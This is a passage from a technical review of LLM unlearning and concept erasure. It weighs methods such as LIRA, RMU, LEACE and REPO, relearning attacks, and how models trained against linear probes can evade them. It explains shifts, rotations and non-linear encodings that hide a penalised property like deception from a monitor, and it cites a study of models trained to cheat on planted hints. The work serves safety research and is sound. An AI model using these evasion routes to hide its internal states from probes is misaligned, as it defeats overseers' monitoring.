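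A bigger rise in forget cross-entropy isn't always better. A model that had never read about malware could still write fluent sentences about computers and predict most of the common words in an answer, so its cross-entropy might be only modestly higher than the original model's. Nobody has measured how high it should be. One column of Gemma's MMLU figures may be a copying error, because its three values for one task are identical to those for the other, which would rarely happen in separate runs.

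### How far accuracy should fall

Gemma started at 58 per cent on the WMDP cybersecurity questions, and guessing among four options gives 25. The target is higher than 25, because some of the questions are harmless. Easley and Farquhar read 128 of them and judged that 20 tested no dangerous knowledge, for example which command changes a file's permissions. If an ideal model guesses on the other 108 and keeps its old accuracy on these 20, it scores

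(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128 = 0.30

The harmless questions tend to be easier, so 0.58 is probably too low for them. If the model gets all 20 right, the ideal score is 0.37, which is what LIRA's model scored. The sample is also small. With 20 harmless questions in 128, the true share could easily be anywhere from 9 to 22 per cent, which would put the ideal score between 0.32 and 0.41 if the model gets every harmless question right.

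The same arithmetic gives a rough limit on how much dangerous knowledge LIRA's model may have kept. If it answered 58 per cent of the harmless questions correctly, it must have answered about 33 per cent of the dangerous ones correctly to reach 37 overall. That is 8 points above guessing, compared with 33 before training, so about a quarter of its advantage over guessing would have remained. If it answered every harmless question correctly, it was guessing on the dangerous ones. RMU's 34 per cent also falls within the ideal range, and its lower score could reflect less dangerous knowledge or the loss of some harmless knowledge.

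The training loop stopped once accuracy fell below 38 per cent, so the close match between the 37 per cent LIRA reached and the ideal of 37 per cent is less impressive than it looks. The result shows that LIRA can reach that level without measurable damage to its retain set, but it doesn't show where accuracy would have settled. Because the measure is noisy, a run can also stop on a chance dip, which makes the result look better than it is. Easley and Farquhar acknowledge a similar effect in their learning curves, which drop steeply at the end because the last point averages only over moments when every run was doing well.

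The baselines had a different stopping rule. Gradient difference ran until its retain cross-entropy passed 3.0 on cybersecurity or 3.5 on TOFU. Text is no longer fully coherent at those levels, so the gradient difference results come from a model that training had already damaged. RMU had the same limits, but its retain cross-entropy hardly moved, so something else must have ended its runs. It is unclear whether more training would have lowered RMU's accuracy further. Easley and Farquhar also searched over the learning rate, the retain weight and the range of layers for LIRA, but only over the learning rate for RMU.

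Gradient difference gave very different results in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026), which compared 12 unlearning methods on LLaMA 3.1 8B using the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP. There, gradient difference reduced accuracy on the dangerous questions to chance, a loss of 55 per cent of the original accuracy, but also reduced accuracy on neighbouring MMLU subjects, such as college biology and computer security, by 59 per cent. So the method can destroy the knowledge if nobody limits it. RMU reduced accuracy by 48 per cent on the dangerous questions and 28 per cent on the neighbouring subjects. An unchanged average over all 57 MMLU subjects, whether for LIRA or RMU, could therefore hide a substantial loss in the few that matter most here.

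### Why an arbitrary boundary suits a classifier badly

Offensive cybersecurity is a coherent subject, so a language model probably represents questions about it differently from other computing questions even before unlearning starts. The 20 authors in TOFU's forget set, by contrast, are an arbitrary subset of the 200. No general property separates them from the rest, so the classifier has to rely mostly on memorising names and details.

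Easley and Farquhar suggest that this may be the worst case for LIRA and a good one for RMU. RMU trains early layers, which mainly process individual tokens, so an author's unusual name is enough to identify the question and move its activations towards the random vector. The results show little of this difference. On Gemma, RMU led in forget accuracy by 1.8 points on TOFU and 2.8 on cybersecurity.

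Twenty authors may be few enough for a 16-layer classifier to memorise. In that case, LIRA may have taught the model to respond differently to particular names, and a question that describes an author without naming them might still get the right answer. The evaluation doesn't include such questions, so a good score on TOFU doesn't rule out a shallow change.

### Overlapping activations

Easley and Farquhar also averaged the activations over each prompt's tokens at the 27th layer of Gemma and plotted them along the single direction that best separated the forget and retain prompts before training. After LIRA, the two distributions overlapped almost completely, but after RMU they did not.

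The plot shows only whether the groups overlap along the chosen direction, and they may still be separable along another. Suppose that before training the forget prompts were at (2, 0) and the retain prompts at (−2, 0), so that the first coordinate separated them. If training moves the two groups to (0, 2) and (0, −2), a plot of the first coordinate shows perfect overlap, but a new classifier would separate them as easily as before using the second. Averaging over tokens can also hide information that only one or two tokens carry.

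There is some reason to expect such a remainder, since a refitted classifier separated the two kinds of prompt just before the last model update in the training loop.

The plot shows whether the model can tell forget prompts from retain prompts, not whether it knows the answers. A person who knows nothing about malware can still recognise a question about it, and a model that confuses malware questions with ordinary ones may still have the facts in its parameters but fail to retrieve them. Testing whether the knowledge remains requires trying to recover the answers. LIRA's strongest results, against backdoors and jailbreaks, don't show whether the knowledge remains either, because they came from the paired method, which had a benign response to copy.

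### Suppression and unlearning

The word "unlearning" covers several goals that require different evidence. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue for restricting it to the removal of a precisely specified part of the training data. Let Θ_R be a model trained from scratch without the forget set, and Θ′ the model after unlearning. Training is partly random, so each is a draw from a distribution of possible models, and approximate unlearning requires

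Dist(distribution of Θ′, distribution of Θ_R) ≤ τ

for a chosen measure of distance and a tolerance τ. The comparison is always with the retrained model. A model that refuses every question about the forget set fails this test, as does one that answers with gibberish, because the retrained model would do neither.

By this definition, WMDP doesn't measure unlearning. It has no exact list of training texts to delete, and success means poor performance on a dangerous subject. Yoon and colleagues call this capability suppression, and they class RMU as a way of obscuring internal representations. TOFU does fit the definition, because a model trained on the 180 retained authors can serve as the reference, but Yoon and colleagues complain that later papers often omit it. Easley and Farquhar compared accuracy on TOFU with chance rather than with this reference. A retrained model might beat chance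 through sensible guessing, or give partly right answers, so a model that scores at chance doesn't necessarily behave like one that never learned the material.

Ataee and Triantafillou use the words almost the other way round. Following earlier work, they call removing particular training examples "untraining" and removing a broad concept or ability "unlearning". In their terms, WMDP is an unlearning benchmark and TOFU is mostly an untraining one. The distinction is the same, and it matters for LIRA because a classifier works best when the examples in the forget set share a concept. In that case, there is no retrained model to measure success against.

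The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) classifies unlearning outcomes by depth. In behavioural suppression, the model stops giving the answers to ordinary prompts but may still hold the knowledge. A deeper change weakens the knowledge in the model's internal representations. True forgetting leaves no trace of the knowledge in the outputs or representations, and remains an open problem for large models. LIRA's accuracy and cross-entropy results establish behavioural suppression, and the activation plot is weak evidence of something deeper.

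### Whether the knowledge comes back

Easley and Farquhar concede that LIRA doesn't protect against someone who can fine-tune the model afterwards. They write that the dangerous knowledge may have been "rendered inexpressible" without being fully removed. This is plausible because training changed only 16 of Gemma's 42 layers, so any knowledge stored in the other 26 is still there.

The usual test is a relearning attack, which fine-tunes the unlearned model on a small part of the forget set and measures how much performance returns. Fast recovery suggests the knowledge was still in the parameters, although some of the gain may come from the new examples themselves. Published results for other methods are discouraging. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested negative preference optimisation (NPO), a method that lowers the probability of unwanted answers, on WMDP's biology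 questions. Three epochs of relearning raised accuracy from 26 to 51 per cent, and increasing the relearning examples to 60 raised it to 63 per cent. With the paper's own protection added, accuracy was 36 per cent after the same 60 examples.

RMU did no better in Ataee and Triantafillou's tests. A modest amount of relearning restored 27 points of accuracy on the dangerous questions. If the methods they describe as falling to chance ended at 25 per cent, the original accuracy was about 56 per cent and RMU had removed about 27 points, so relearning seems to have restored everything RMU removed. The model trained with gradient difference regained almost nothing, but only because it had collapsed and could hardly do anything, so its resistance to relearning doesn't count in the method's favour.

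Differences in forget accuracy before the attack can mislead in the same way. If a method removed little, the model has little to regain, so a small recovery looks like durability. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) deals with this by saving the model after every epoch of unlearning, attacking each saved copy, and comparing copies that had the same forget accuracy before the attack. Comparing LIRA and RMU this way, at a forget accuracy of, say, 37 per cent, would also remove the effect of their different stopping rules.

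No published relearning test covers LIRA, but one covers a related method, PRISM, from Yan, Liu and Jiang's *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025). They trained a model on unpaired forget and retain texts against a probe that stayed frozen throughout. Their suppression loss is cross-entropy with the flipped label. They combined it with NPO and a technique that makes the forget loss less sensitive to small parameter changes.

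In one test, they made a model forget the text of the Harry Potter books. They then fine-tuned it on 100 samples from the forget set and measured how closely it could continue passages word for word, on a scale from 0 to 100. After 50 steps, the RMU model's score had risen from 0.4 to 92, while the PRISM model's was still about 0.1. The PRISM model reached 13 after 100 steps. It regained knowledge of the plot more quickly than the exact text. Its score on questions about the books rose from 0 to 38 over the same 100 steps, while the RMU model's reached 53.

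Yan and colleagues also tested PRISM with only the probe removed. After 100 steps of relearning, verbatim recall reached 11.1 without the probe and 6.8 with it, and question scores reached 41 without it and 33 with it. The probe slowed relearning somewhat but didn't prevent it, so most of PRISM's advantage over RMU must come from its other parts.

Fine-tuning can also undo training that was meant to change a model's behaviour rather than remove knowledge. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following planted hints, then tried several ways of stopping them. Ordinary training on good answers cut the cheating rate of the larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, from 70 to 6 per cent, but such suppression was often easy to reverse. Their own method, which was usually more durable, trains the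 model to recover from half-written bad answers, and so covers situations that a well-behaved model would seldom reach by itself. Ordinary training held up better, however, when a smaller model was heavily retrained on the cheating data. He, Jiang and colleagues also retrained models on unrelated reasoning problems, which is a useful addition to relearning attacks because many developers fine-tune a model without wishing to restore what its makers removed.

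### What remains in the hidden features

One can also look for the missing answers without changing the model. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) explains how they could survive in the model's activations. A model's last step multiplies the final activation by a matrix W to get one score per token, then converts the scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. So if v is a direction for which Wv has the same value in every entry, information stored along v has no effect on the output, and a model can suppress an answer without erasing it.

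LIRA froze the late layers, so they can't have learned to ignore the knowledge. But the trained layers could have moved the knowledge into directions that the late layers already ignored.

To test existing unlearning methods, Reisizadeh and colleagues fitted a new output matrix to the activations at each layer of an unlearned model. They trained it to produce the correct answers to 80 per cent of the forget questions and tested it on the other 20 per cent. On TOFU, news articles and WMDP's biology questions, it recovered much more than the models' own outputs revealed. The RMU result is the most informative for LIRA. RMU had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy of the methods compared on WMDP, 31 per cent against about 42 for two variants of preference optimisation, and had also done well when its makers tested it with linear probes. Yet when the new matrix had to write out answers, it recovered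 more from the RMU model than from the models trained with those two variants. A model can therefore have low accuracy and resist linear probes while still containing recoverable knowledge.

These numbers may overstate what remained, because the new matrix is large and can learn facts from its own training questions that help with held-out questions on the same subject. Fitting the same kind of matrix to a model that never saw the forget set would show how much of the recovery comes from the matrix itself.

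Two studies outside language-model unlearning found the same gap in simpler settings. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* reports that linear probes on the hidden features of unlearned classifiers recover nearly the original accuracy, because unlearning had mostly misaligned the last layer with those features. In *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), a small network kept information about a known target feature below an activation threshold, and restoring one parameter to its earlier value partly exposed that information. That paper explicitly doesn't extend its conclusion to language models.

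Reisizadeh and colleagues later developed PARS, a method that trains against this kind of leakage. It fits an output matrix to the activations at several layers, then updates the model to make the best such matrix worse at predicting the forget texts, alongside the usual forget and retain losses. Like classifier-guided LIRA, PARS trains against a classifier that is updated as the model changes, but its classifier predicts the content of the answers, while LIRA's detects only the subject of the question. On TOFU, 13.0 per cent of the PARS model's answers still contained the correct information, compared with 18.6 per cent for NPO. After relearning, the figure was 20.4 per cent for both.

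PARS did better on news articles, where relearning brought verbatim recall back to 26.8, compared with 41.3 for a method designed to resist relearning. The PARS score is 35 per cent lower, not 61 per cent lower as the paper's text says. On questions about the articles, PARS had lowered the score from 63.7 to 40.1, and relearning raised it only to 45.3, compared with 50.1 for the other method. Relearning restored about a fifth of what PARS had removed, but PARS had left well over half of the original score intact.

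## Earlier attempts to erase attributes by training against a classifier

Training a network to defeat a classifier on its own activations is older than large language models. Researchers first did it to help a network cope with data from a new source, then to hide a writer's race or gender, and more recently to remove toxic language. The early work used unpaired groups of examples, as unlearning does. In one clear case from that work, the classifier used in training could no longer detect an attribute, but a newly trained classifier could.

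### Making two sources of data look alike

Suppose a company has book reviews labelled positive or negative and wants to classify unlabelled reviews of kitchen appliances. No book review has a counterpart among the appliance reviews. Ganin and colleagues started from a theorem about this problem, called domain adaptation. The error in the new domain is at most the sum of the error in the old one, a measure of how well a classifier can tell the two domains apart, and terms for sample size and for how well the best single classifier could do on both. They therefore wanted activations from which a classifier could predict whether a review is positive but not which domain it came from.

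Their network has three parts. An encoder with parameters θ_f turns the review into an activation, a label predictor with parameters θ_y guesses the label from it, and a domain classifier with parameters θ_d guesses the domain. If L_y is the label predictor's loss and L_d the domain classifier's, the objective is

E = L_y(θ_f, θ_y) − λ L_d(θ_f, θ_d)

The encoder and label predictor minimise E, while the domain classifier maximises it. L_d has a minus sign, so maximising E means lowering the domain classifier's own loss. Training looks for a saddle point, where neither side can gain by changing its own parameters alone. With a learning rate μ, the updates are

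θ_y ← θ_y − μ ∂L_y/∂θ_y

θ_d ← θ_d − μλ ∂L_d/∂θ_d

θ_f ← θ_f − μ (∂L_y/∂θ_f − λ ∂L_d/∂θ_f)

Only the minus sign inside the last bracket differs from ordinary training, and the gradient reversal layer supplies it. The layer sits between the encoder and the domain classifier, passing activations forward unchanged and multiplying the gradient by −1 on the way back. Suppose raising one number in the activation would raise the domain classifier's loss at a rate of 0.3. Ordinary training would lower that number, but the encoder receives −0.3 and raises it. The domain classifier comes after the layer, so it still learns from the ordinary gradient. An implementation should add λL_d to the loss, because the layer already flips the sign. The paper's formula for the combined loss subtracts λL_d, which, with the layer in place, would train the classifier to fail and the encoder to make the domains easier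 to tell apart.

All three parts learn in the same step, whereas LIRA's loop first refits its classifier to the current activations. Ganin and colleagues did give the classifier a head start in their image experiments. The weight λ on the encoder's reversed gradient followed

λ = 2 / (1 + e^(−10p)) − 1

where p is the fraction of training completed. It rose from 0 to 0.46 after a tenth of the run and 0.99 after half, while the classifier learned at full strength throughout.

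On Amazon reviews, the method beat an ordinary network on nine of twelve pairs of product types, but eight of those nine gains were less than a percentage point. The gains on images were much bigger. A network trained on plain handwritten digits recognised 52 per cent of digits blended into photographs, and adversarial training raised this to 77 per cent. A network trained on labelled examples of the blended digits recognised 96 per cent.

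Ganin and colleagues also fitted new linear classifiers to the review activations and found that the two domains had become harder to tell apart. The domains didn't need to become indistinguishable, because leftover domain information does no harm if the label predictor works. Hiding a person's race from a hiring system is more demanding, because any leftover information could still affect the system's decisions.

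### An attribute the adversary no longer finds

Elazar and Goldberg (2018) had this kind of use in mind in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, although they tested on tweets. A small recurrent network read each tweet word by word, and its final activation fed a classifier for a main task. The task was to predict either whether the tweet's emojis, which had been removed beforehand, were positive or negative, or whether the tweet mentioned another user. A second classifier, the adversary, tried to guess the author's race, gender or age from the same activation through a gradient reversal layer. The race labels were estimated from location and wording, so they were unusually easy to predict from text.

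Each experiment had at least 160,000 training tweets and 10,000 for evaluation, balanced so that guessing would be right half the time. After training, Elazar and Goldberg froze the encoder and fitted a new classifier to its activations, using the same architecture as the adversary and the same tweets. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with and without the adversary in training.

| Main task | Attribute | Fresh classifier, no adversary | Fresh classifier, with adversary | Main task, no adversary | Main task, with adversary |
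|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 | 67.4 | 64.7 |
| Mention | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 | 81.2 | 81.5 |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 | 77.5 | 75.6 |
| Mention | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 | 74.7 | 72.5 |

The adversary's accuracy ended near 50 per cent. In the first row it scored 49.0 per cent, but the fresh classifier scored 56.0 per cent on the same tweets. Adversarial training cut the fresh classifier's advantage over guessing by 59 per cent for race in the sentiment task, but by only 16 per cent for gender.

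The encoder hadn't fully removed the attribute even from the tweets it trained on, so a failure to generalise to new tweets can't fully explain the leak. When Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested new classifiers entirely within the training tweets, the classifiers still scored between 58 and 64 per cent. Making the adversary stronger helped only sometimes. In the sentiment task, using five adversaries at once lowered the score for predicting race to 54.8 per cent, but with ten the network couldn't learn the main task. Tripling the adversary's weight made the leak worse, at 60.2 per cent.

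They also tried periodically resetting the adversary's parameters, and training it for several epochs before letting its gradient reach the encoder. Neither improved the results. This is weak evidence against refitting, but they didn't test a loop that retrains the classifier to a set standard before every update.

A fresh classifier's results can also be misleading. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) repeated the gender and age experiments in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*. After adversarial training, the fresh classifier scored 53.7 per cent for gender and 53.5 per cent for age on held-out tweets from the original collection. On other tweets, blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts, it scored between 48 and 51 per cent in six of eight tests. The classifiers fitted without adversarial training also transferred badly, so much of the signal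 was probably specific to the original collection.

Barrett and colleagues didn't retest race, where the leak was largest. They also applied the old classifier to the new texts instead of training a new one on them. A new classifier might have found a different signal. Their result makes the 2018 paper weaker evidence that the networks were biased in general, but it doesn't explain the gap between the adversary and the fresh classifier, which appeared in the data both had used.

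### Why chance accuracy proves little

An adversary's accuracy is only a lower bound on how accurately someone could predict the attribute from the activations, because the best classifier of the same kind would do at least as well as the adversary does with its current parameters.

Suppose the encoder represents one group as +1 and the other as −1, and the adversary has learned which is which. If the encoder swaps the signs, the adversary misclassifies every example until it relearns the rule, and by then the encoder may have swapped them back. The adversary's accuracy averages 50% over time, even though a single number always separates the groups perfectly. An adversary can also get stuck if its weights shrink towards zero. It then gives nearly the same output for every text and passes back almost no gradient, so the encoder gets little training signal to remove the remaining group information.

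It isn't known which of these happened in the tweet experiments, but the adversary's accuracy may sometimes have been further from 50 per cent than "around 50 per cent" suggests. Elazar and Goldberg treat 49 per cent as equivalent to 51, since anyone can reverse a classifier's answers. Their figures imply that the final accuracy of the adversary for race in the mention task was 3.9 points above or below 50, which is much too far to be chance with 10,000 tweets.

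*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports that a suitable non-linear classifier can still partly recover protected attributes from language models fine-tuned with an adversary.

### Removing an attribute by formula

An adversary is unnecessary if the attribute only has to be hidden from linear classifiers. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) derives a formula that edits the activations without changing the model's parameters. The formula requires a group label for each example but no matched prompt pairs.

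The formula rests on the theorem that linear classifiers can achieve no lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss such as cross-entropy, exactly when the groups have the same mean activation. A short argument proves that equal means are sufficient. A linear classifier's average score over a group is its score at the group's mean, and with a convex loss, the average loss over the group is at least the loss at that average score. If the means are equal, the classifier can therefore do no better than to give every example the same score.

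Many edits would equalise the means, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least on average. For two groups with mean difference δ, overall mean μ and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, it reduces to

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

The fraction is a linear classifier's score for x, and the edit subtracts δ multiplied by that score. Suppose the activation has two coordinates with overall mean zero, variances 6 and 1, and covariance 1, and the groups differ only in the mean of the first coordinate. Setting the first coordinate to zero would equalise the means, with an average squared change of 6. LEACE instead replaces the first coordinate with its best linear prediction from the second, which here is the second coordinate's own value, and this reduces the average squared change to 5.

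Belrose and colleagues tested this on short biographies, using activations from BERT, an early language model. After the edit, linear classifiers predicted the person's gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. The gap between men and women in how often the classifier predicted their profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But refitting the profession classifier on the edited activations raised the gap to 0.158, undoing about two-thirds of the improvement.

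A likely reason is that the groups can have equal means overall and still differ within each profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a binary task and a binary attribute. If the two are correlated, any edit that hides the attribute from linear classifiers both overall and within each task label also destroys the linear signal for the task.

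The guarantee also holds only for the data used to compute the edit, and may fail on new data. It does not cover non-linear classifiers. Suppose every acceptable example has an activation of 0, while undesired examples have +1 three times out of four and −3 otherwise. Both means are 0, so LEACE has nothing to remove, yet a classifier that checks whether the activation is zero makes no mistakes. Even ranking the examples by raw activation gives an AUROC of 0.75, because an undesired example ranks above an acceptable one three times out of four. A logistic probe fitted to the same data would get an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because its best weight is zero. He and colleagues point out that the probe's result holds by construction and is no evidence about leakage elsewhere.

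Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide an attribute from every non-linear classifier without damaging the rest of the activation, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. They also leave open whether a model trained under a linear constraint would learn to encode the attribute non-linearly.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) offers a guarantee that also covers non-linear classifiers. It holds only if the edited activation is statistically independent of the attribute and the original activation can be perfectly reconstructed from the edited one and the attribute's value. Training on finite data isn't certain to meet either condition.

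### Toxic tokens and paired continuations

Gradient reversal has since returned in a method for language models. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, call it REPO. Each of their 24,576 prompts has two continuations, a non-toxic one that the model wrote by default and a toxic one produced by steering the model with a toxicity probe. A small classifier with one hidden layer of 16 units reads the activation of each token after the last transformer layer and guesses which kind of continuation it belongs to. The loss is

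L = α × average of KL(P₀ ‖ P) over non-toxic sequences + (1 − α) × classifier's cross-entropy over both kinds

with a reversal layer between the classifier and the language model. Only the output layer comes after this point. If the activations for toxic and harmless continuations really matched there, the next-token probabilities would match too.

For Gemma 2B, the table shows the average toxicity of the model's continuations, as scored by Perspective API, an external toxicity detector not used in training. The first test uses prompts from the paired dataset, and the second uses RealToxicityPrompts, a set designed to provoke toxic text. Relearning means fine-tuning on ten toxic examples for three epochs.

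| Method | Paired prompts | After relearning | RealToxicityPrompts | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.208 | | 0.486 | |
| REPO | 0.083 | 0.108 | 0.215 | 0.257 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.146 | 0.169 | 0.244 | 0.304 |
| NPO | 0.247 | 0.255 | 0.439 | 0.461 |
| RMU | 0.206 | 0.329 | 0.356 | 0.579 |

REPO gave the lowest toxicity before and after relearning, and MMLU accuracy barely changed, from 41.8 to 42.2 per cent. On the paired prompts, however, relearning increased toxicity about as much after REPO (0.025) as after direct preference optimisation (0.023), so REPO's model remained less toxic there because it started lower. NPO left the model more toxic than the original on the same prompts, which suggests that this baseline was poorly tuned.

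REPO's advantage was clearer under an attack that automatically searches for additions to the prompt that move the model's activations back towards the original model's. On GPT-2 Medium, the attack raised toxicity from 0.224 to 0.660 in the model trained with direct preference optimisation, but only from 0.206 to 0.208 in the model trained with REPO.

On GPT-2 Small, the smallest model, training against a linear classifier cut toxicity on the paired prompts from 0.281 to 0.136, while training against a classifier with a hidden layer cut it to 0.102. This fits the limit on linear erasure, since a linear classifier gives no signal about non-linear traces. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues describe the result as erasure, but they don't report fitting a new classifier to the trained model's activations. Their evidence is that the behaviour became rarer and harder to restore.

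Despite the method's name, no term in its loss compares a toxic continuation with the harmless one for the same prompt. The classifier receives one token's activation at a time, so the same loss could be computed on two unrelated sets of text. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues value the pairs because pairing holds topic and length roughly constant.

The formula suggests that pairing has a further benefit. The loss also averages over the prompt's tokens, which have identical activations in both sequences because each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. Each prompt activation therefore appears once with each label. The classifier can do no better than give both labels equal probability, and the two gradients then cancel, so the pressure falls only on the continuations. With unpaired text, the prompts would differ between the two sets, and training would also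 push the model to erase their subjects. The paper has no run with the pairs broken up, so how much this matters in practice is unknown.

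## A small network trained against a linear probe

The tweet experiments showed that an attribute can survive training against an adversary, but those networks were too complicated for anyone to trace how it survived. Smaller cases are easier to follow. A few lines of arithmetic describe the whole evasion in two dimensions, and an experimenter can give a network of 192 neurons a task that it can't do well without the penalised information.

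### A shift in two dimensions

A two-coordinate example illustrates the uniform shift that *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* found in language models. Suppose the activations of harmful texts average (2, 1) and those of benign texts average (−2, −1). The probe's score is the first coordinate, z = h₁, and it flags any text that scores above 0, so it flags the harmful mean and passes the benign one.

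Training then uses the margin loss max(0, 1 + z), which is 3 at the harmful mean. If training shifts every activation by −3 along the first coordinate, the means move to (−1, 1) and (−5, −1). The loss at the harmful mean falls to 0, and the probe flags neither mean. But the difference between the means is still (4, 2), so a new boundary at −3 on the first coordinate would separate them again.

The next layer can cancel the shift by changing its constant terms, or biases. Suppose one of its neurons computes 2h₁ + h₂ + 1, which is 6 at the original harmful mean and 0 after the shift. Raising the neuron's bias from 1 to 7 restores the 6. It also restores the original value for every other text, because all the texts moved by the same amount, so the retain loss is 0 too.

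The intended solution would move the harmful activations to (−2, −1), where the benign ones are. The later layers would then process a harmful prompt like a benign one, and both losses would again be 0. Since the shift gives the same losses, the outcome depends on which solution gradient descent reaches first.

The shift has an advantage because the probe's gradient is the same vector for every text with a loss above zero. These gradients add up in any parameter that affects all texts equally, such as the bias of the layer before the probe. Moving only the harmful texts requires parameters whose effect depends on the text's content.

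### The directions a probe leaves free

The probe's score in this example depends on only one of the two coordinates. In Gemma 2 9B, whose activations have 3,584 numbers, a linear probe leaves 3,583 independent directions in which an activation can move without changing its score. Sixteen probes at the same layer would still leave at least 3,568. Even the direction that a probe measures is only partly constrained, since any score below −1 satisfies the margin loss.

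The number of free directions matters only if those directions can hold the undesired property. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, fitted linear probes to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 55 kinds of harmful request, such as racial hatred and employment scams. They then deleted each probe's direction from the activations and fitted a new probe to what was left. The new probes were also highly accurate. Deleting all 55 directions raised the model's share of safe responses to a set of harmful prompts only from 89 to 91 per cent.

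This evidence is limited, partly because each probe learned from only ten harmful prompts and ten ordinary ones. The original probes averaged 90 per cent accuracy on held-out text from the same collections but only 65 per cent on other collections, so they had probably learned some incidental differences between the datasets. The second round of probes may just have found more of these differences. The model also already responded safely to most of the prompts, which left little room for improvement.

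A successful second probe doesn't show that the model stores the property twice. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026) points out that a label that depends on one hidden number can be predicted from many coordinates if that number is mixed into all of them. If an activation has two coordinates and both contain the number, deleting one leaves the other. The number of directions one has to delete is therefore a poor measure of how complex a concept is, although a single remaining copy is enough for the model to evade the probe.

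A model can also rearrange its directions without changing its answers at all. A comment under the post *No, detached linear probes won't save us* gives the argument. Take an invertible matrix A. Multiply every matrix that writes to the activations by A⁻¹, and every matrix that reads from them by A. The activation h becomes A⁻¹h, and a layer that used to compute Wh now computes

(WA)(A⁻¹h) = Wh

Every later result is unchanged, but the old probe now computes w·(A⁻¹h), which may have little to do with the property. Many language models rescale each activation according to its length before passing it to a layer. This limits A mostly to rotations, but there are still infinitely many possible rotations.

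Approximate freedom may be common too. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, increased traits such as politeness and formality in two models by adding a vector to their activations at a middle layer. Adding a second, random vector at right angles to the first changed the measured traits by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.13 in Qwen2.5-3B, over ten random vectors. They treat changes below 0.2 as negligible. However, the random vectors had a length of 1, which may be small compared with the activations, so longer vectors in the same directions might have changed the traits more.

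### What refitting changes

Once the trainer has refitted the probe with its boundary at −3, the harmful mean scores 2 again and the loss returns to 3. Rearranging the directions doesn't help the model either, because a refitted probe can use the weights Aᵀw, which give every text exactly its old score:

(Aᵀw)·(A⁻¹h) = w·h

Drift of this kind also happens without any penalty. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fitted to a model partway through training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. The information was still there, because a linear map plus a shift, fitted on pairs of old and new activations, restored the probes' performance in all nine cases. A falling score on an old probe may therefore have nothing to do with evasion, and a trainer needs to refit the probe to keep measuring the same property.

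Refitting the probe can't cancel an update that moves the two classes by different amounts. If the harmful mean moves by −3 and the benign mean by −2, the gap along the first coordinate narrows from 4 to 3, and moving the boundary doesn't widen it again. Training against a refitted probe can therefore make progress where training against a frozen one fails. But the gap can also narrow without any important change, because the model could divide the first coordinate by 1,000 and have the next layer multiply it back. The probe can counter this with larger weights, or the trainer can rescale the activations to a fixed variance before scoring them.

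By the theorem behind *LEACE*, linear classifiers become useless exactly when the two classes have the same mean. The means may coincide because the model now represents harmful and benign prompts alike, which is the intended result. They may also coincide while the model keeps the two apart in a way that no linear classifier can detect. Suppose half the harmful texts are at (1, 1) and half at (−1, −1), while half the benign texts are at (1, −1) and half at (−1, 1). Both means are (0, 0), and every linear score has an AUROC of 0.5. Yet

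|h₁ + h₂| − |h₁ − h₂|

is 2 for every harmful text and −2 for every benign one. A few ordinary neurons can compute this, so the later layers can still act on the difference.

Training does sometimes remove the information. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* also describes an objective that pulled a model's activations towards a reconstruction made from a probe's output. The model predicted text as well as before, but even freshly trained probes became less accurate. That drop alone wouldn't rule out a non-linear encoding, but the objective reduced any variation the probe couldn't recover, so it would have worked against a hidden copy too. A penalty on a linear probe's score doesn't constrain the rest of the activation in this way.

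### A network that needed the penalised variable

A toy experiment from 2026 tested whether gradient descent would find a non-linear encoding when a linear probe was refitted throughout training. The network receives 32 ordinary features and one extra number, s, which stands for something a developer would want to detect, such as deception. For each feature, the network has to compute a saturation function, which levels off instead of rising indefinitely, and the correct output depends on s. The activation has 64 numbers, and twelve blocks of 16 neurons take turns reading it and adding their results. Unlike a language model, the network has no tokens and no attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens.

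A linear probe reads the activation after the second block and tries to tell high values of s from low ones. The network's loss is

L = L_task + λ L_probe

where L_task is the mean squared error on the outputs. L_probe depends on how far each activation lies from the probe's boundary and on which side, after the activations have been rescaled to unit variance. It leaves out the highest and lowest 5 per cent of scores. The experimenter refitted the probe every two training steps so that the network couldn't escape it by a shift or a rotation.

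Discarding s would raise the task loss. The first two blocks have only 32 neurons between them, too few to finish the calculation for all the features, so the network still needs s afterwards. If it used s in those two blocks and then erased it, its task loss would be about 0.02 at best, compared with the roughly 0.007 that the trained network reached.

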